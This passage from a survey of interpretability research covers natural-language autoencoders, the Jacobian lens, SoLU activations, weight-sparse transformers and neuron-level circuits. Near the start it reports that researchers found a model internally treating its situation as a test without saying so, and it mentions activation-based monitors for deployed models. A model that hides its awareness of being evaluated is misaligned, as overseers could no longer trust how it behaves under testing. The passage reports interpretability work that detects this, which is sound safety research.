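According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text has proved easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another tries to recover the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method has the structure of a sparse autoencoder, but text replaces the list of feature strengths, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size or label thousands of features.

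Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these descriptions to find cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They confirmed their findings with other methods. Such checks are necessary because training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description of one activation may identify what a layer represents on a given input, but it is not a rule, because it does not specify what the network would do if the input changed.

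A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts represented there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. A linear map can show an intermediate result, such as a number needed for the next step of a calculation, but not how the network produced it.

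Dictionaries remain in use alongside these tools. Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates* called sparse autoencoders a "valuable tool" and introduced a version that works with averages over a whole turn of a conversation. Anthropic has also built monitors for its deployed models using methods that translate activity into text, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

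## Readable neurons again, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who use feature dictionaries leave a network unchanged and look for better directions in its activations. Other researchers have returned to single neurons. Some of them train new models to have readable neurons, as researchers did in the 1990s with penalties and pruning, while others study ordinary models and argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place.

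A few neurons can be enough to produce a behaviour without each of them having a meaning a person can state. The network constructed for MONK-1 classifies every robot correctly with three hidden units, none of which stands for a concept.

### Neurons that compete

Shortly before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the feedforward layers of language models. Unlike ordinary activation functions, theirs, called SoLU, makes each neuron's activation depend on the whole layer:

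SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The fractions for all the neurons add up to 1, so a neuron with a large net input suppresses the others. With four neurons, net inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (2, 0, 2, 0). Net inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly change, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it.

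This change alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalization, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard mean and spread for each token. The new models, the largest with about 50 billion weights, then performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

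Members of the team read passages that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model it came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons they judged interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. They judged 60 neurons from each model, so the difference in the 64-layer model is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

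In a one-layer model, some neurons amounted to complete rules, with a readable condition and a readable conclusion. A neuron in such a model affects only the output, so its outgoing weights show which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron was active on base64 text and made further base64 text more likely.

However, the normalization that restored performance may also have brought back features spread across several neurons. Suppose a feature gives four neurons net inputs of (1, −1, 1, −1). SoLU reduces them to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), but normalization turns these back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Someone who examines the activations before normalization, as the team did, would see only a weak trace of a feature that the next layer receives at full strength.

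Elhage and colleagues found signs of such hidden features. One of them sorted about 1,000 examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization than before. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which stage each example came from. The team concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to read but may make others harder to find.

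They later lost confidence in their measure too, because it was based only on strong activations. An activation function that favours large activations could improve the score without removing a neuron's other meanings.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of nonzero weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

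The limit on nonzero weights discourages the model from spreading a concept over more neurons than necessary. Ordinary weight decay sometimes splits one job between two units, but under this limit that split uses two nonzero weights instead of one.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. It fixed the nodes outside that circuit (neurons or attention channels, for example) at their average activations. Among models with the same prediction loss on ordinary code, circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero.

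The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the circuit can treat a long nested list as a flat one. In a constructed example, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. But two open brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is below the cut-off. Gao and colleagues predicted this error and found it in the full model and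 in dense models of similar ability. They also caused errors in the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Predicting new errors is a stronger test of an explanation than agreement on the original task.

Only some nodes had a single meaning across all the training text. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes had more than two meaningful levels. In the bracket task, one node distinguished text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. An on-or-off rule would lose part of this information, as it would for the generation unit in Hinton's family-tree network.

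Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both circuit size and predictions, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes both the computing power needed and this limit on size as obstacles.

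### Circuits that pruning creates

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller.

Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn this task, so pruning had probably created the circuit by its choice of what to remove.

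Nodes also changed roles between the pruned circuit and the full model. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. A label based on the circuit would therefore misdescribe the neuron or channel in the full model.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. Drori pruned the model using only sentences about a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't fit the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many pruned circuits gave it almost none. These circuits had high fidelity on the sentences used for pruning but followed a different rule from the full model.

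Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. Drori also set removed activations to zero instead of their average, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

### Conditions for single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning for particular tasks. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where this changed the model's predictions across ordinary text. A language model then wrote a short Python condition describing those places. To test the condition, the researchers put the weight back only where the condition held and calculated

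recovery = (L_removed − L_condition) / (L_removed − L_full)

Here L_full is the full model's loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_condition is the loss when the weight is restored only where the condition holds. A condition passed if it recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect and its opposite recovered no more than 25%. It also had to hold at no more than half of the positions, which ruled out conditions that are almost always true.

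The table shows how many nonzero weights had a condition that also worked reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable condition |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

One weight in OpenAI's model mattered at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responded to numbers had nine nonzero incoming weights, with separate conditions for cases such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

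Changing the language model that writes the conditions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The rates for dense models may be low partly because a single weight matters little when there are many others, and a tiny effect is hard to describe. Even a reliable condition identifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

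### Small circuits in ordinary models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires no special training. The team, mostly at the research organisation Transluce, began by citing Smolensky's 1986 chapter for the point that concepts need not align with individual neurons, then asked whether neurons can still give small circuits. They argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the output of each feedforward layer, after a matrix of weights had mixed its neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller.

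The main test used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Let m be the model's preference for "are" over "is", measured by the difference between their scores before the scores become probabilities. For a neuron with activation v on the first phrase and v′ on the second, its estimated effect is

(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

The derivative shows how much m would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. To calculate it, the researchers treated each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, its value on that input. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, averaged over many pairs, and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured

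faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_none is the preference when every neuron is at its average. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 reproduces the full model's preference on average.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 such neurons, roughly 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on this task, counting one neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. Removing these neurons almost eliminated the preference. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size.

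A commenter on Drori's post suspected that recent neuron circuits might share the problem of pruned circuits but had not checked. If many removed neurons have effects that cancel out, a small circuit can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The risk seems smaller here because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects instead of searching for a combination that gave the right answer.

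#### What the neurons mean

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons that were active on every task, they found a circuit of 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states.

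Changing the activation of one especially influential neuron in the "say a capital" group was alone enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that some single neurons have a clear role. But the 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense.

Their unfiltered list for verb agreement is less tidy. Each neuron has automatic descriptions of its positive and negative activations. For the top neuron at the subject of the sentence, these are the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers read examples themselves and found that its negative activations mark plural subjects in English, a more useful meaning than the descriptions suggested. The description of another neuron in the circuit refers to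 the term "Times", which has no obvious connection with verbs.

A neuron's meaning can also depend on the kind of text. One neuron's activation is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural words in German and Ukrainian. A rule that equates positive activation with "plural" might work on the English test sentences but fail on German ones, and high faithfulness on the English sentences would not reveal this.

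*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that dictionaries and neurons differ less than researchers had assumed. It examined 13 transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate feedforward layers. In late layers, more than half of the activity came from features that closely matched a single neuron. These features reappeared in different training runs and accounted for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. The remaining features captured something that no single neuron did. A feature that matches a neuron is less likely to be an accident of training the dictionary, but the match doesn't show what either one means.

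### Old and new constraints

| Approach | What it constrains | Effect on performance | Use on an existing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, 1990s | Values of weights or activations | Depended on the problem | Changes the network |
| Pruning, 1990s | Number of weights | Sometimes improved predictions | Changes the network |
| SoLU | Activations, through competition | Little change, with normalization | Needs a new model |
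| Weight-sparse training | Number of nonzero weights | Needs 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | Early results only |
| Neuron circuits | Nothing | None | Works directly |

Pruning hurt performance less in the 1990s partly because many networks had more weights than their small data sets could justify, so removing some reduced overfitting. OpenAI's data set had 35 billion tokens. A model that learns from so much text can probably use most of its weights, so limiting their number hurts performance more.

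Blasig's 1994 penalty specified the values a readable unit's weights should have, while OpenAI's limit restricts only how many weights are nonzero. Neither guarantees meaningful units. If inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the weights and biases are of the kind Blasig used, the readable four-unit network for MONK-1 has 11 weights and five biases, and the three-unit network that mixes shape and colour has 12 weights and four biases. Both have 16 nonzero numbers, so a limit on the total would not favour the readable one.

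Craven's objection about inductive bias also applies to the new models. The SoLU models matched ordinary ones in overall performance, though they seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. Sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models with different random starting weights do.

Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Each test used four-layer models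 and one channel that the researchers chose by hand.
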